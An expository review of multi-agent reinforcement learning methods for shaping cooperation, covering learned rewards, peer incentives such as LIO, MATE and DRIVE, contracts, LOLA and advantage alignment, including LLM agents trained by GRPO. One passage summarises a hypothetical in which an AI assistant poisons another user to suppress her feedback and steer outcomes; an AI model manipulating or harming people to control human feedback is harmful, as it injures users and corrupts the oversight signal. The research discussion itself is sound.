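In Harvest, five agents trained by PPO on their own apples exhausted the supply and never recovered, but agents trained with MARP learned to preserve it. One version of the predictor, which compared all the agents' combined experience, learned on its own to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for one with others nearby. The other version, which compared individual agents' experience, showed no such difference, although its agents also learned restraint.

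In this second version, equality steadily declined when the metric was total harvest. Equality stayed high when the metric was harvest multiplied by equality, but someone first had to notice the problem and change the metric.

Caftory and colleagues call MARP a proof of concept. A formula ranked the episodes, so the experiment doesn't test whether noisy or inconsistent human judgements would be good enough. The baselines rewarded each agent for its own apples, and one of them, deep Q-learning, slowly learned to avoid the tragedy. Because the metric is the total harvest, a plain team reward would have been a more demanding baseline.

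### Reward programs written by a language model

A language model can propose complete reward functions as code. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, March 2026) tested this in Overcooked, a game where two cooks make and deliver soup. Both agents receive 20 points for each delivery and nothing for the steps before it. The language model writes a program that gives each agent an auxiliary reward for intermediate progress, and a fixed factor sets how much the auxiliary reward adds to the shared one.

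The language model wrote four candidate programs in each of two generations. Before training, an automatic check confirmed that every program accepted the right inputs, returned the right outputs, always gave the same result for the same input and could handle missing information. The check also limited the size of the rewards. If a program crashed or contained a syntax error, the model could try to repair it a limited number of times.

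The search then trained a new pair of agents with each valid program. It ranked programs only by the points the agents earned from deliveries, so a program couldn't rank higher just by giving large bonuses. Before the second generation, the language model also received measurements of how strongly the agents' actions depended on each other, how closely their auxiliary rewards moved together and how evenly the program divided them.

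The four kitchens pose different problems, and the best program scored higher than the baseline in every one:

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Baseline | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | Passing ingredients across a barrier | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | Moving around a loop without blocking | 13 | 102 | 153 |
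| Asymmetric Advantages | Using different access to supplies | 231 | 322 | 381 |

In Forced Coordination, later programs divided the auxiliary rewards more evenly between the agents. This makes sense because neither agent can deliver soup without the other, so both need guidance.

Urgun and Gungor report a nearly twelvefold increase in deliveries in Coordination Ring, but the figures they give, 0.15 and 7.65 deliveries, differ by a factor of 51. The 0.15 is probably a misprint for 0.65, because a return of 13 at 20 points per delivery works out to 0.65 deliveries, and an increase from 0.65 to 7.65 is nearly twelvefold.

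A more serious problem is that the baseline received only the delivery reward. The results therefore show that bonuses for intermediate steps help, but not that a language model writes better bonuses than a person. The search also selected the best of up to eight training runs in each kitchen, and the reported variation is between test episodes rather than repeated training runs. Some of the smaller gains could therefore be due to luck or extra computation, though these are unlikely to explain the whole improvement in Coordination Ring.

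### The claim that reward engineering is ending

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su and colleagues make the much broader claim that designing rewards by hand is becoming obsolete. They give three reasons: language expresses intentions that are hard to turn into numbers, a language model can revise rewards as behaviour changes, and people can understand and check a written objective more easily than a list of weights.

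Su and colleagues' best evidence for the first reason is EUREKA, a system in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions for 29 simulated robot tasks. Its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks. This comparison is stronger than the one in Overcooked, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that direct multi-agent demonstrations are still limited.

They also cite the success of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, but concede that this isn't multi-agent learning. The example is also doubtful evidence against reward engineering, since someone still has to write the rule that decides whether an answer is correct.

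Describing a goal in words doesn't remove the need for design either. Su and colleagues point out that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping. Choosing between these meanings is much the same as choosing a coupling weight, but the choice is easier to overlook in a sentence than in a formula.

Two of the paper's proposed experiments could settle some of this. One would compare language-model rewards with published expert rewards and with evolutionary search, using ten training runs for each. The other would add two agents to a group of four during training and measure how quickly coordination recovers. Su and colleagues say the claimed shift would be premature for multi-agent systems if language-model rewards consistently did worse even after revision. For now, they expect language models to draft rewards that engineers then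 refine, which is much more plausible than the title's claim.

### When each agent learns its own shaping

All the successful methods above use some shared judgement of the group's behaviour. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) instead tests agents that each learn their own auxiliary reward from local observations. In its experiment, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding.

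| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned shaping for each agent | −24.20 | 0.888 |
| Independent learners | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| Central critic during training | 1.92 | 0.273 |

The difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant. The independent learners already had hand-written bonuses for approaching and covering landmarks, so the experiment shows that learned shaping added no detectable benefit to those bonuses.

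Akella gives three causes. The agents' policies change at the same time, so each shaping network has to adapt to behaviour that keeps changing. Credit assignment becomes harder as the number of possible joint actions grows. Finally, rewards based on local observations can improve an agent's own result without improving the team's. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so they remain possible explanations.

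There may be a simpler explanation. Each shaping network was trained jointly with its agent's policy, and the paper describes no separate outer score to test whether a change in the shaping had helped the team. If there was none, it is unclear what would have trained the networks to produce useful rewards.

The comparison with the central critic is hard to interpret. Distances and collision penalties only subtract from the reward, so a score of 1.92 must include some hand-written bonuses, yet the agents with that score covered the fewest landmarks. A central critic also improves the estimates used in training rather than the rewards, so its success wouldn't show that rewards need central design. The results come from one environment and three random seeds, so they count against this method but don't establish a fundamental limit.

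### What people still choose

These searches have automated choosing numbers and, in Overcooked, writing code. People still choose the form of $\eta$, which determines what a search can find. For example, Wang and colleagues' evolved networks take only the players' rewards as input, so they can't directly reward cleaning the river. People also choose the training population. A reward that works among copies of the same learner may fail with unfamiliar partners, and few of these experiments tested that.

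The choice of outer score matters most, because the search exploits any error in it. If a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma gets 1.5 instead of 0, one agent defecting while the other cooperates gives a total reward of −1.5, which is better than the −2 from mutual cooperation. When each agent trains on a weighted average of the two rewards, this unequal outcome is stable if the weight on the other's reward is between about 0.22 and 0.56. Above 0.56, both agents cooperate.

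A search that maximises the total will choose a weight in the lower range, leaving one agent with −3 and the other with 1.5. If the designer wanted both agents to do reasonably well, the total was the wrong score to maximise, and a better search would find the unwanted outcome more reliably.

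## Agents that learn to reward each other

An agent can also learn which of its co-players' actions to reward. It needs no outer score for the group, because it evaluates the rewards it gives by their effect on its own return. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang and colleagues built such an agent, LIO, which learns an incentive function alongside an ordinary policy.

### Learning through the recipient's update

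Suppose agent 1 gives rewards to agent 2. Agent 2 updates its policy to increase the sum of its environment reward and the rewards from agent 1. The agents then play another episode, which agent 1 uses to adjust the rewards it gives. Like MetaGrad's central designer, agent 1 follows a gradient through agent 2's update, but it tries to raise its own return from the environment instead of a group score.

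The prisoner's dilemma is small enough to work through by hand. Let agent 1 pay $\eta_C$ when agent 2 cooperates and $\eta_D$ when it defects. Without payments, agent 2 loses 1 by cooperating, whatever agent 1 does. One update therefore changes its probability of cooperating, $q$, by

$$\Delta q = a\,(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1)$$

where $a$ is the step size. With $a = 0.01$, a gap of 2 between the payments raises $q$ by 0.01, and a gap of 0.5 lowers it by 0.005.

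Agent 1 gains 2 whenever agent 2 cooperates, so the derivative of its return is $2a$ with respect to $\eta_C$ and $-2a$ with respect to $\eta_D$. Each update of the incentive function therefore raises the reward for cooperating and lowers the reward for defecting. Once the difference between the two rewards exceeds 1, agent 2 starts to cooperate more. Agent 2 also learns to reward agent 1 in the same way, and Yang and colleagues prove that the pair converges to mutual cooperation. In 20 training runs with neural networks, pairs of LIO agents ended close to the best total of −2 per round.

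When paired with an ordinary learner that couldn't give rewards, a LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself, since it received no reward for cooperating. Their total reward was close to −3, which is better than under mutual defection, but the partner depended on the LIO agent's rewards.

### What a payment costs the payer

LIO subtracts $c$ times the total reward an agent gives to others from the objective of that agent's incentive function, but subtracts nothing from the reward used to train its policy. The convergence proof ignores this penalty, and the prisoner's dilemma experiments set it to zero.

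Including the full cost can prevent payments altogether. In the example above, the derivative with respect to $\eta_C$ becomes $2a - cq$. With $a = 0.01$, $q = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, this is −0.48, so the payment shrinks to zero. This happens because the payer bears the whole cost at once, but the derivative includes the benefit of only one small learning step. With $c = 0.001$, the derivative is positive.

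Yang and colleagues found that training was sensitive to $c$. Large values drove payments to zero before either agent could learn their effect, while a value of zero risks wasteful payments. Values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. They used 0.0001 in Cleanup, where a payment of 2 points counts against the payer as only 0.0002. In Escape Room they counted the full cost but updated the incentive function for it at a tenth of the normal learning rate. LIO's payments are therefore closer to newly created reward than to a transfer.

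### Escape Room and Cleanup

In Escape Room, some agents must take a penalty for pulling a lever so that others can leave. The highest possible total reward is 9 with two agents and one puller, and 8 with three agents and two pullers. LIO agents came close to both. Ordinary policy-gradient learners ended with negative totals because they either stayed where they were or went straight to the closed door.

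LIO normally has access to its co-players' policy parameters. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that estimates those policies from observed actions, and it solved both games more slowly. This version still needed access to the co-players' observations and rewards, which a separate owner may not want to reveal.

In the two-agent Cleanup experiments, one agent learned to clean the river while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Over five runs on each of two maps, these pairs collected far more than selfish learners or inequity-averse agents, and nearly matched a central learner trained on the joint reward. The selfish learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

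The rewards didn't always stay accurate. Yang and colleagues tested the apple picker's incentive function on scripted partners at several points during training. Early on, it rewarded successful cleaning significantly more than firing the cleaning beam and missing the waste. After 40,000 episodes it also rewarded misses, probably because the apple picker's real partner had stopped missing and training no longer provided examples of the difference.

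### Gifts and tokens

Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup proposed a simpler scheme called gifting. It adds an action that sends a fixed reward to a co-player, and the agent learns when to use it as it learns any other action. A gift usually changes the co-player's behaviour only in later episodes, so the giver faces the same delay as a central designer that learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues gave ordinary learners such an action in Escape Room, the results varied widely between runs.

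*Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), tested two kinds of gifting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and both ended in mutual defection. Their own scheme, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), replaces the decision to give with a fixed protocol. An agent that is doing at least as well as it predicted sends each neighbour a token worth $x$. The neighbour adds the token to its own reward, then sends back $+x$ if it is doing at least as well as it predicted and $-x$ otherwise.

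In MATE, each agent trains on the sum of its environment reward, the largest token it receives and the smallest response it receives. One dissatisfied neighbour can therefore penalise an agent even if all the others are satisfied. Unlike LIO, which allows only positive rewards between agents, MATE lets agents penalise each other, and it doesn't need to observe co-players' actions.

In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) work out the effect on a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used here, agent 1 trains on

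| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | $-1 + 2x$ | $-3 + x$ |
| **Agent 1 defects** | $-x$ | $-2$ |

Cooperation is at least as good as defection against a cooperator when $x$ is at least 1/3, and against a defector when $x$ is at least 1. A token worth 1 is therefore just large enough in both cases.

MATE earned the highest total reward in the Coin Game with four agents and in Harvest with twelve. In the twelve-agent Harvest game, LIO, gifting and selfish learners improved at first but then became more aggressive and overharvested, while MATE agents kept cooperating. With six agents competing for the apples, all four methods earned similar totals.

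### Payments that keep pace with rewards

A fixed token stops working if the environment's rewards grow. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is multiplied by ten and the token stays at 1, cooperating against a defector gives −29 and defecting gives −20. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives −8 and defecting gives −1. The agents face the same dilemma as before, but the token is too small to change their choice.

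Learned incentives can fail in the same way. Agent 2 now loses ten points by cooperating, but LIO caps each incentive at 3, so the gap between the two incentives can never exceed 3. Many training methods normalise returns so that their overall size doesn't matter. Altmann and colleagues point out that this doesn't help, because normalising the total leaves the ratio of incentive to environment reward unchanged.

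Their method, Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), makes the payment depend on the rewards themselves. An agent that is doing at least as well as it predicted sends its current reward $u_i$ to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average $\bar u_j$ and returns the difference:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \bar u_j - u_i$$

The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its training reward. A neighbour that gets several requests calculates several differences and subtracts the lowest from its own training reward.

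Suppose agent 1 keeps defecting against a cooperator. It reports 0, its partner's average is −3, and the difference is −3. Agent 1 then trains on −3 and its partner on 0, so they have swapped rewards. Cooperation is now better than defection against both a cooperator (−1 instead of −3) and a defector (0 instead of −2). Multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies the differences by ten, and cooperation remains the better choice.

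The proof assumes that the exploited agent's average reward has already fallen to −3. With two agents, the defector's own reward cancels out, and the defector trains on its partner's recent average reward. If most recent rounds were mutual cooperation, that average is about −1, so a single defection gives almost the same training reward as cooperating. Repeated defections lower the average and increase the penalty.

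Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve, using 20 runs of 4,000 epochs each. With stable rewards, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well in the larger games. They then applied four changes to the rewards during training:

| Change | Size relative to the original rewards | DRIVE | MATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | From 1 to 5 times | Little effect | Held up only in Harvest |
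| Exponential decay | From 1 to about 0.02 times | Little effect | Cooperation fell |
| Growth in steps | 10 times at first, then rising | Little effect | Cooperation fell |
| Shrinking wave | Near zero three times, then fading out | Brief dips, then recovery | Cooperation fell and did not recover from dips |

LIO's performance held up under all four changes in the four-agent Coin Game but got worse in the other games. In some games MATE did worse than selfish learners.

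Estimates of each game's payoffs suggest why MATE survived steady growth only in Harvest. The token has to cover both the loss from cooperating with a defector and a third of the gain from defecting against a cooperator. In two-player versions of the games, the required token is about 0.2 in Harvest, 0.5 in the Coin Game and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Fivefold growth raises these requirements to 1, 2.5 and 5, but the actual token was still worth 1.

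All four changes affected every agent equally. If only agent 2's rewards tripled, mutual cooperation would yield −1 for agent 1 and −3 for agent 2, and DRIVE would treat the difference as exploitation. DRIVE also requires agents to reveal their actual rewards, whereas a MATE token shows only that an agent is doing at least as well as it predicted.

### Recipients left worse off

An agent that rewards another for a behavior gains most if it can stop once the recipient has learned to keep doing it. In a University of Edinburgh master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) proposes a measure of this exploitation. An agent is exploited if its environment reward plus the rewards it receives from other agents is less than it would have earned by learning independently and ignoring those agents' rewards.

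LIO's own results include an example from an asymmetric Escape Room. Agent 1 can leave through the door, while agent 2 can only pull the lever, for a reward of −1, or stay where it is, for 0. When agent 1 used LIO to learn what rewards to give agent 2, agent 2 averaged less than 0 even with those rewards included, while agent 1 earned close to the maximum. Yang and colleagues explain that agent 1 didn't have to keep giving more than 1, because by the time it gave less, agent 2 was exploring too little to go back to staying put.

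A recipient that keeps learning has some protection against reduced payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, its probability of cooperating starts to fall as soon as the gap between the payments drops below 1. But it has to defect often enough to discover that the payment no longer makes cooperating worthwhile, and each defection risks disrupting cooperation that is still fair.

Chelărescu tested a more direct remedy by giving LIO agents an action that rejects rewards from other agents. This prevented exploitation, but cooperation usually failed too. This may be because exploring agents reject rewards at random, which weakens the rewards' effect. If an agent is offered a reward of 1.5 for pulling the lever but rejects half of these rewards, it receives 0.75 on average, which is less than the penalty for pulling the lever. It then learns not to pull it. This suggests that an agent needs some idea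 of what the arrangement is worth before it chooses whether to refuse.

### Letting others pay

When several agents benefit from the same action, each would prefer that another agent reward it. Suppose an agent loses 6 points by cleaning a river, and each of ten other agents gains 2. Together the ten gain 20, but any one of them that gave the cleaner 6 points alone would have a net loss of 4. An agent whose incentive function counts only its own return and the full amount it gives away therefore has no reason to give the cleaner those 6 points.

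Small groups can sometimes avoid this. LIO agents also solved an Escape Room with five agents and three pullers, in which each of the two agents that left could have waited for the other to reward the pullers. But leaving earned each of them 10, and a puller needed only slightly more than 1, so either could have rewarded all three and still made a net gain. The cleaning example is harder because no single agent can profitably provide all the reward needed. MATE avoids the problem because an agent loses no reward by sending a token, but this means that tokens create new reward instead of transferring it.

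Agents can also exploit the protocol. Phan and colleagues trained one agent that accepted MATE tokens but never sent any, so no other agent could send it a negative response. In the four-agent Coin Game, the group's total fell below LIO's but stayed above that of selfish learners. In Harvest there was no loss, perhaps because agents there communicate only with neighbours they can see.

DRIVE has a similar gap. A defector that doesn't report its reward keeps the 0 it earned, and its partner is left with −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent loses the benefits of the exchange over time, but in their two-player analysis it avoids the penalty. In larger groups, one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that reports its reward. Altmann and colleagues concede that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never reports.

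### Changing what a co-player wants

Payments can also encourage behaviour that doesn't benefit the group. When MATE tokens were worth more than 1, a single agent in the four-agent Coin Game often learned to "bribe" the others to move away, then collected the coins alone. Phan and colleagues saw signs of the same behaviour in LIO with two agents, where one seemed to collect most of the coins while paying the other to go elsewhere.

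High-value tokens can also replace the task as the main source of reward. In Harvest with tokens worth more than 2, most agents near a neighbour earned more by exchanging tokens and doing nothing else than by picking apples. Only agents with no neighbours nearby kept harvesting. MATE doesn't deduct tokens from the sender, so even with tokens worth 1, the same as an apple, twelve agents can create up to 24 points at every step.

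An agent may also influence a co-player's reward without rewarding it directly. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, considers AI assistants that infer their rewards from what their human users do. In his hypothetical example, two people want different mixes of two vaccines, and each has an assistant that can make them. One assistant could poison the other's user so that she gives no feedback. The other assistant would then never learn which mix she wanted, and the first could steer its actions.

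Ward suggests having each assistant assume that all humans have similar values. The assistant could then learn about its own user's preferences from the other person's choices, so it would have a reason to observe those choices instead of interfering. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah objected that this reason disappears once the assistant has learned what it can. Ward had already listed this weakness, and noted that humans may not have similar values. His argument is theoretical, but it shows that refusing direct payments wouldn't fully protect a co-player's reward.

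### Contracts

Phillip Christoffersen and colleagues proposed contracts in which agents voluntarily agree, before they play, to binding transfers of reward under stated conditions. Agents then don't have to accept or reject each payment.

Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma requires a lone defector to pay its partner $k$:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | $-3 + k$, $-k$ |
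| **Agent 1 defects** | $-k$, $-3 + k$ | −2, −2 |

If $k$ is greater than 1, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Both agents should accept the contract because they expect −1 each with it and −2 each without it. The transfers sum to zero, so the agents can't increase their total reward by passing it back and forth. DRIVE's swap has the same effect as this contract with $k = 3$, except that a DRIVE agent can avoid the transfer by staying silent, which an enforced contract doesn't allow.

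A contract prevents the payer from stopping payments once its partner has formed a habit, since the payment is due whenever the condition is met. But someone has to detect a lone defection and collect the payment. This is easy in a payoff table with two actions, but in Harvest an enforcer would first have to decide how many apples count as too many, and an agent might overharvest where the enforcer can't see it.

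Reaching agreement also becomes harder as the group grows. If a contract needs everyone's consent, one agent can hold out for better terms. An agent may prefer to stay out of a contract that binds only those who sign, and benefit from the others' restraint. Phan and colleagues describe an earlier market-based scheme in which agents make bilateral agreements. The scheme requires a central function to redistribute the rewards, and each agent's set of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

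### How much the agents decide

LIO leaves the most to the agents, but its designers still capped the rewards agents could give each other and set the weight of the penalty for giving them. In Cleanup, they also gave the incentive function a direct signal showing which agents had used their cleaning beams. The agents learned that cleaning was worth rewarding, but this signal gave them a strong hint about which behavior to reward.

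MATE and DRIVE leave less to learning, although their agents need no central controller. A person wrote the rule that turns an agent's situation into a reward for another agent, and the agents learn only how to act under it. In that sense, the coupling is set by hand even when the agents learn to cooperate. With contracts, agents can choose the terms, but the designer determines which contracts are possible and how they are enforced.

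In all of these schemes, the designer also decides that a payment counts as reward. A company that trains all the agents can make that decision. It could also choose fixed coupling weights, which are easier to inspect, so learned payments are most useful to it when the right incentives depend on particular actions or change during training.

If the agents had different owners, each owner would have to let a rival's agent alter their own agent's training signal. The payments in these experiments are only numbers added to that signal, so an owner has little reason to accept them from a rival unless they come with something useful, such as money or computing time.

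## Cooperation without any transfer of reward

Owners who won't let a rival's agent change their own agent's training signal may still let the two agents interact. If the agents interact repeatedly, each can respond to how the other has behaved. A selfish agent then has a reason to cooperate, even though nobody has added, shared or transferred any reward.

### Why reciprocity is hard to learn

Tit-for-tat is the simplest example. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating always costs an agent 1 and gives its co-player 2. Suppose the co-player responds only to the agent's last move, and its probability of cooperating is higher by $d$ after cooperation than after defection. Cooperating then costs the agent 1 now and earns it an extra $2d$ in the next round. If rewards lose value by a factor $\gamma$ with each round of delay, cooperating pays when

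$$2\gamma d > 1$$

Against tit-for-tat, $d$ is 1, so cooperating yields a higher return than defecting whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/2. At $\gamma = 0.96$, the value that Foerster and colleagues used, cooperating yields the higher return only if $d$ exceeds about 0.52.

Untrained agents are usually far below that threshold. They cooperate about half the time whatever the co-player did, so $d$ is close to 0 and an agent gets nothing in return for cooperating. Training therefore makes both agents cooperate less before either has learned to respond to the other. Reciprocating increases an agent's reward only once the co-player also reciprocates.

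A small share of reciprocating partners would change this. In a game of 100 rounds, tit-for-tat earns more on average than constant defection if just over 1 per cent of co-players use tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. But agents that learn in small steps must first pass through weak reciprocity, and while $d$ is below 1/2, each of them still gains by defecting.

### Steering the co-player's next update

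Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives an agent a reason to become responsive before its co-player does. Unlike an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent maximises the return it would get after the co-player's next learning step:

$$V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two policies' parameters, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the agents' expected returns, and $\eta$ is the co-player's step size. To a first approximation, agent 1 then moves its parameters in the direction

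$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\, \left(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\right)^\top \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

The added term multiplies agent 1's gain from a change in agent 2's policy by agent 1's influence on the direction of that change.

Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability $(1+d)/2$ after agent 2 cooperates and $(1-d)/2$ after agent 2 defects, while agent 2 cooperates with a fixed probability of 1/2. Agent 1 then cooperates half the time at any $d$, so its ordinary gradient on $d$ is zero. Averaged over a long game, agent 2's gradient on its own cooperation is $2d - 1$. Raising $d$ shifts agent 2's learning towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1, so the LOLA term, $2\eta(2-d)$, is always positive. Agent 1 therefore becomes more responsive, and once $d$ passes 1/2, agent 2 starts learning to cooperate. In a single-round game the LOLA term is zero, because agent 1's choice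 doesn't affect what agent 2 gains by cooperating.

With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat in 81 per cent of cases and averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of full cooperation. In a separate comparison, two ordinary learners averaged −1.99 each and two LOLA agents −1.04 each. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. An owner therefore gains by switching to LOLA whichever of the two methods the other owner uses, which isn't true of adopting a team reward.

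LOLA's main weakness is that it assumes the co-player is an ordinary learner with known parameters. In the Coin Game, about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour, but this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer each other's parameters from play. When two LOLA agents play each other, the assumption is also false, since neither is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. LOLA agents can even move away from a stable outcome.

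### Advantage alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced the simulated learning step with a simpler assumption. They suppose that a co-player seeks to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the higher the return it expects from that action. Agent 1 can influence those expected returns through its later behaviour. This leads to a modified advantage for agent 1 at time $t$:

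$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k\right) A^2_t$$

$A^1$ and $A^2$ are the two agents' ordinary advantages, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the co-player's choices depend on expected return. The sum in brackets is positive if the game has recently gone better than average for agent 1.

Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +2 for agent 2, and $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5. If agent 1's past advantages sum to +2, the modified advantage is $-1 + 0.5 \times 2 \times 2 = +1$, so training makes the helpful action more likely. If they sum to −2, the modified advantage is −3, and training makes the action less likely. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned policies close to tit-for-tat.

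The factor in front of $A^2_t$ works like a coupling weight that becomes positive when the co-player has treated the agent well and negative when it has treated the agent badly. The agents transfer no reward, but a person wrote this rule, and training requires the co-player's advantages. Advantage alignment is therefore less emergent than its selfish objective suggests.

Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. This keeps good equilibria stable, but constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term doesn't push agents out of it once they have settled there.

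They also tested the method in a seven-player version of Commons Harvest, with five copies of the trained agent and two exploiters that overharvest. On a scale where a random agent scores 0, their best agent averaged 1.63, and no baseline averaged above 0.94. That agent was the best of ten training runs, so its score doesn't measure the method's typical performance.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

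The Google experiment that Weis and colleagues published in February 2026 needs no hand-written model of how a co-player learns. Learners play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, half the time against each other and half against random fixed strategies. Every payoff is 2 higher than in the earlier table, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. No label identifies the co-player, so a learner has to infer from the moves what kind of co-player it faces.

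Weis and colleagues tested A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, and their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the course of a game, simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours the actions with better predicted returns. With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other.

The best reply to a fixed strategy usually wouldn't involve cooperating. If a strategy responds only to the learner's last move, and its two response probabilities are random, $d$ exceeds 1/2 only one time in eight, and defection is the best reply in the other cases. Weis and colleagues therefore tested their explanation in stages.

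At first, a PPI agent trained only against fixed strategies. It learned to recognise its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. Its network weights didn't change while it played, so it adapted using only the record of earlier rounds.

They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, a strategy against which the co-player does best by cooperating but gets little of the benefit. For example, an extorter might cooperate with probability 0.6 after the co-player cooperates and never after it defects. Each cooperative move reduces the co-player's reward by 1 and brings back $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ on average, so the co-player does best to cooperate in every round. It then earns 0.2 a round and the extorter earns 1.4. The new agent couldn't extort an agent that always defected, but an agent that adapts to its co-player will cooperate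 because it earns more that way than from mutual defection.

The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 per round. The A2C version earned about 1.25 against its own frozen opponent, apparently by using a more irregular strategy.

In the last stage, two extorters trained against each other. If both kept to the 0.6 strategy above, cooperation would die out, since each would return only 60 per cent of the other's cooperative moves. But both are still learning, and each gets back 1.2 for every 1 it gives up by cooperating, so both gain by cooperating more. In the experiment, cooperation rose both within games and over training. Both the PPI and A2C pairs moved towards cooperation, but some A2C pairs later collapsed into mutual defection.

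The mixed training combines these stages. Games against fixed strategies keep the agents adaptive, and games between learners turn their attempts at extortion into cooperation.

Learners defected after either of two changes to their training. In one, Weis and colleagues told each learner which fixed strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner, so it no longer had to infer anything from play. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies. For PPI, this also changed the pretraining data, so the A2C result is clearer evidence that varied co-players matter.

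A simpler explanation also fits both results. Learners might discover that cooperating earns more reward against the few responsive fixed strategies and apply the same habit to each other, which they couldn't do if labels let them tell opponents apart. The separate stages favour the extortion account, because the extorters became more cooperative after the fixed strategies were removed from training. But A2C was unstable in that stage.

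The experiment used one game with two players and two actions, and recurrent networks with only 128 hidden units. The designers also chose the pool of co-players. The fixed length of the game may matter too. In theory, a known last round undermines cooperation, because defecting is best in that round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a larger model might be able to count the rounds.

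### Language models that learn to be greedy

Language models often start out cooperative, but Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary training, in which each agent maximises its own reward, removes this tendency. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO in games against copies of themselves.

One of the three games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the moves renamed A and B. In another, two agents divided hats, books and balls, which could be worth 1 or 10 to each agent. In the third, Trust-and-Split, the agents divided coins. Private rock, paper or scissors hands determined which agent valued each coin at 10 and which at 1. The agents exchanged messages before proposing a split, and their total reward was highest if the agent that valued the coins more got all of them.

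In all three games, every model's average reward converged to the level of greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents reported their hands honestly but then demanded all the coins.

LOLA would be impractical at this scale because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues adapted advantage alignment instead. They also added games against stored earlier versions of the agent, and estimated advantages by comparing games that started from the same random conditions. These are the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for agents based on Qwen2.5 7B:

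| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Ordinary GRPO | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| GRPO on summed rewards | GRPO on summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| GRPO on summed rewards | Ordinary GRPO | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Ordinary GRPO | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage alignment | GRPO on summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

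Agents trained on the sum of both rewards do best with each other but are easy to exploit. Agents trained with advantage alignment earn less with each other but lose little to greedy agents. They also take some advantage of unconditional cooperators.

On these averages, advantage alignment is a better choice than ordinary GRPO for an owner who sees at least about a 10 per cent chance of the other owner adopting it. If the other owner uses advantage alignment, doing the same earns 41.6 instead of 30.0. If the other uses ordinary GRPO, advantage alignment earns 1.3 less than ordinary GRPO would. The averages are rough, though, because the results of advantage alignment against itself varied widely between runs. An owner also doesn't need to see a rival's rewards, because the agent trains against copies of itself and needs no reward information afterwards.

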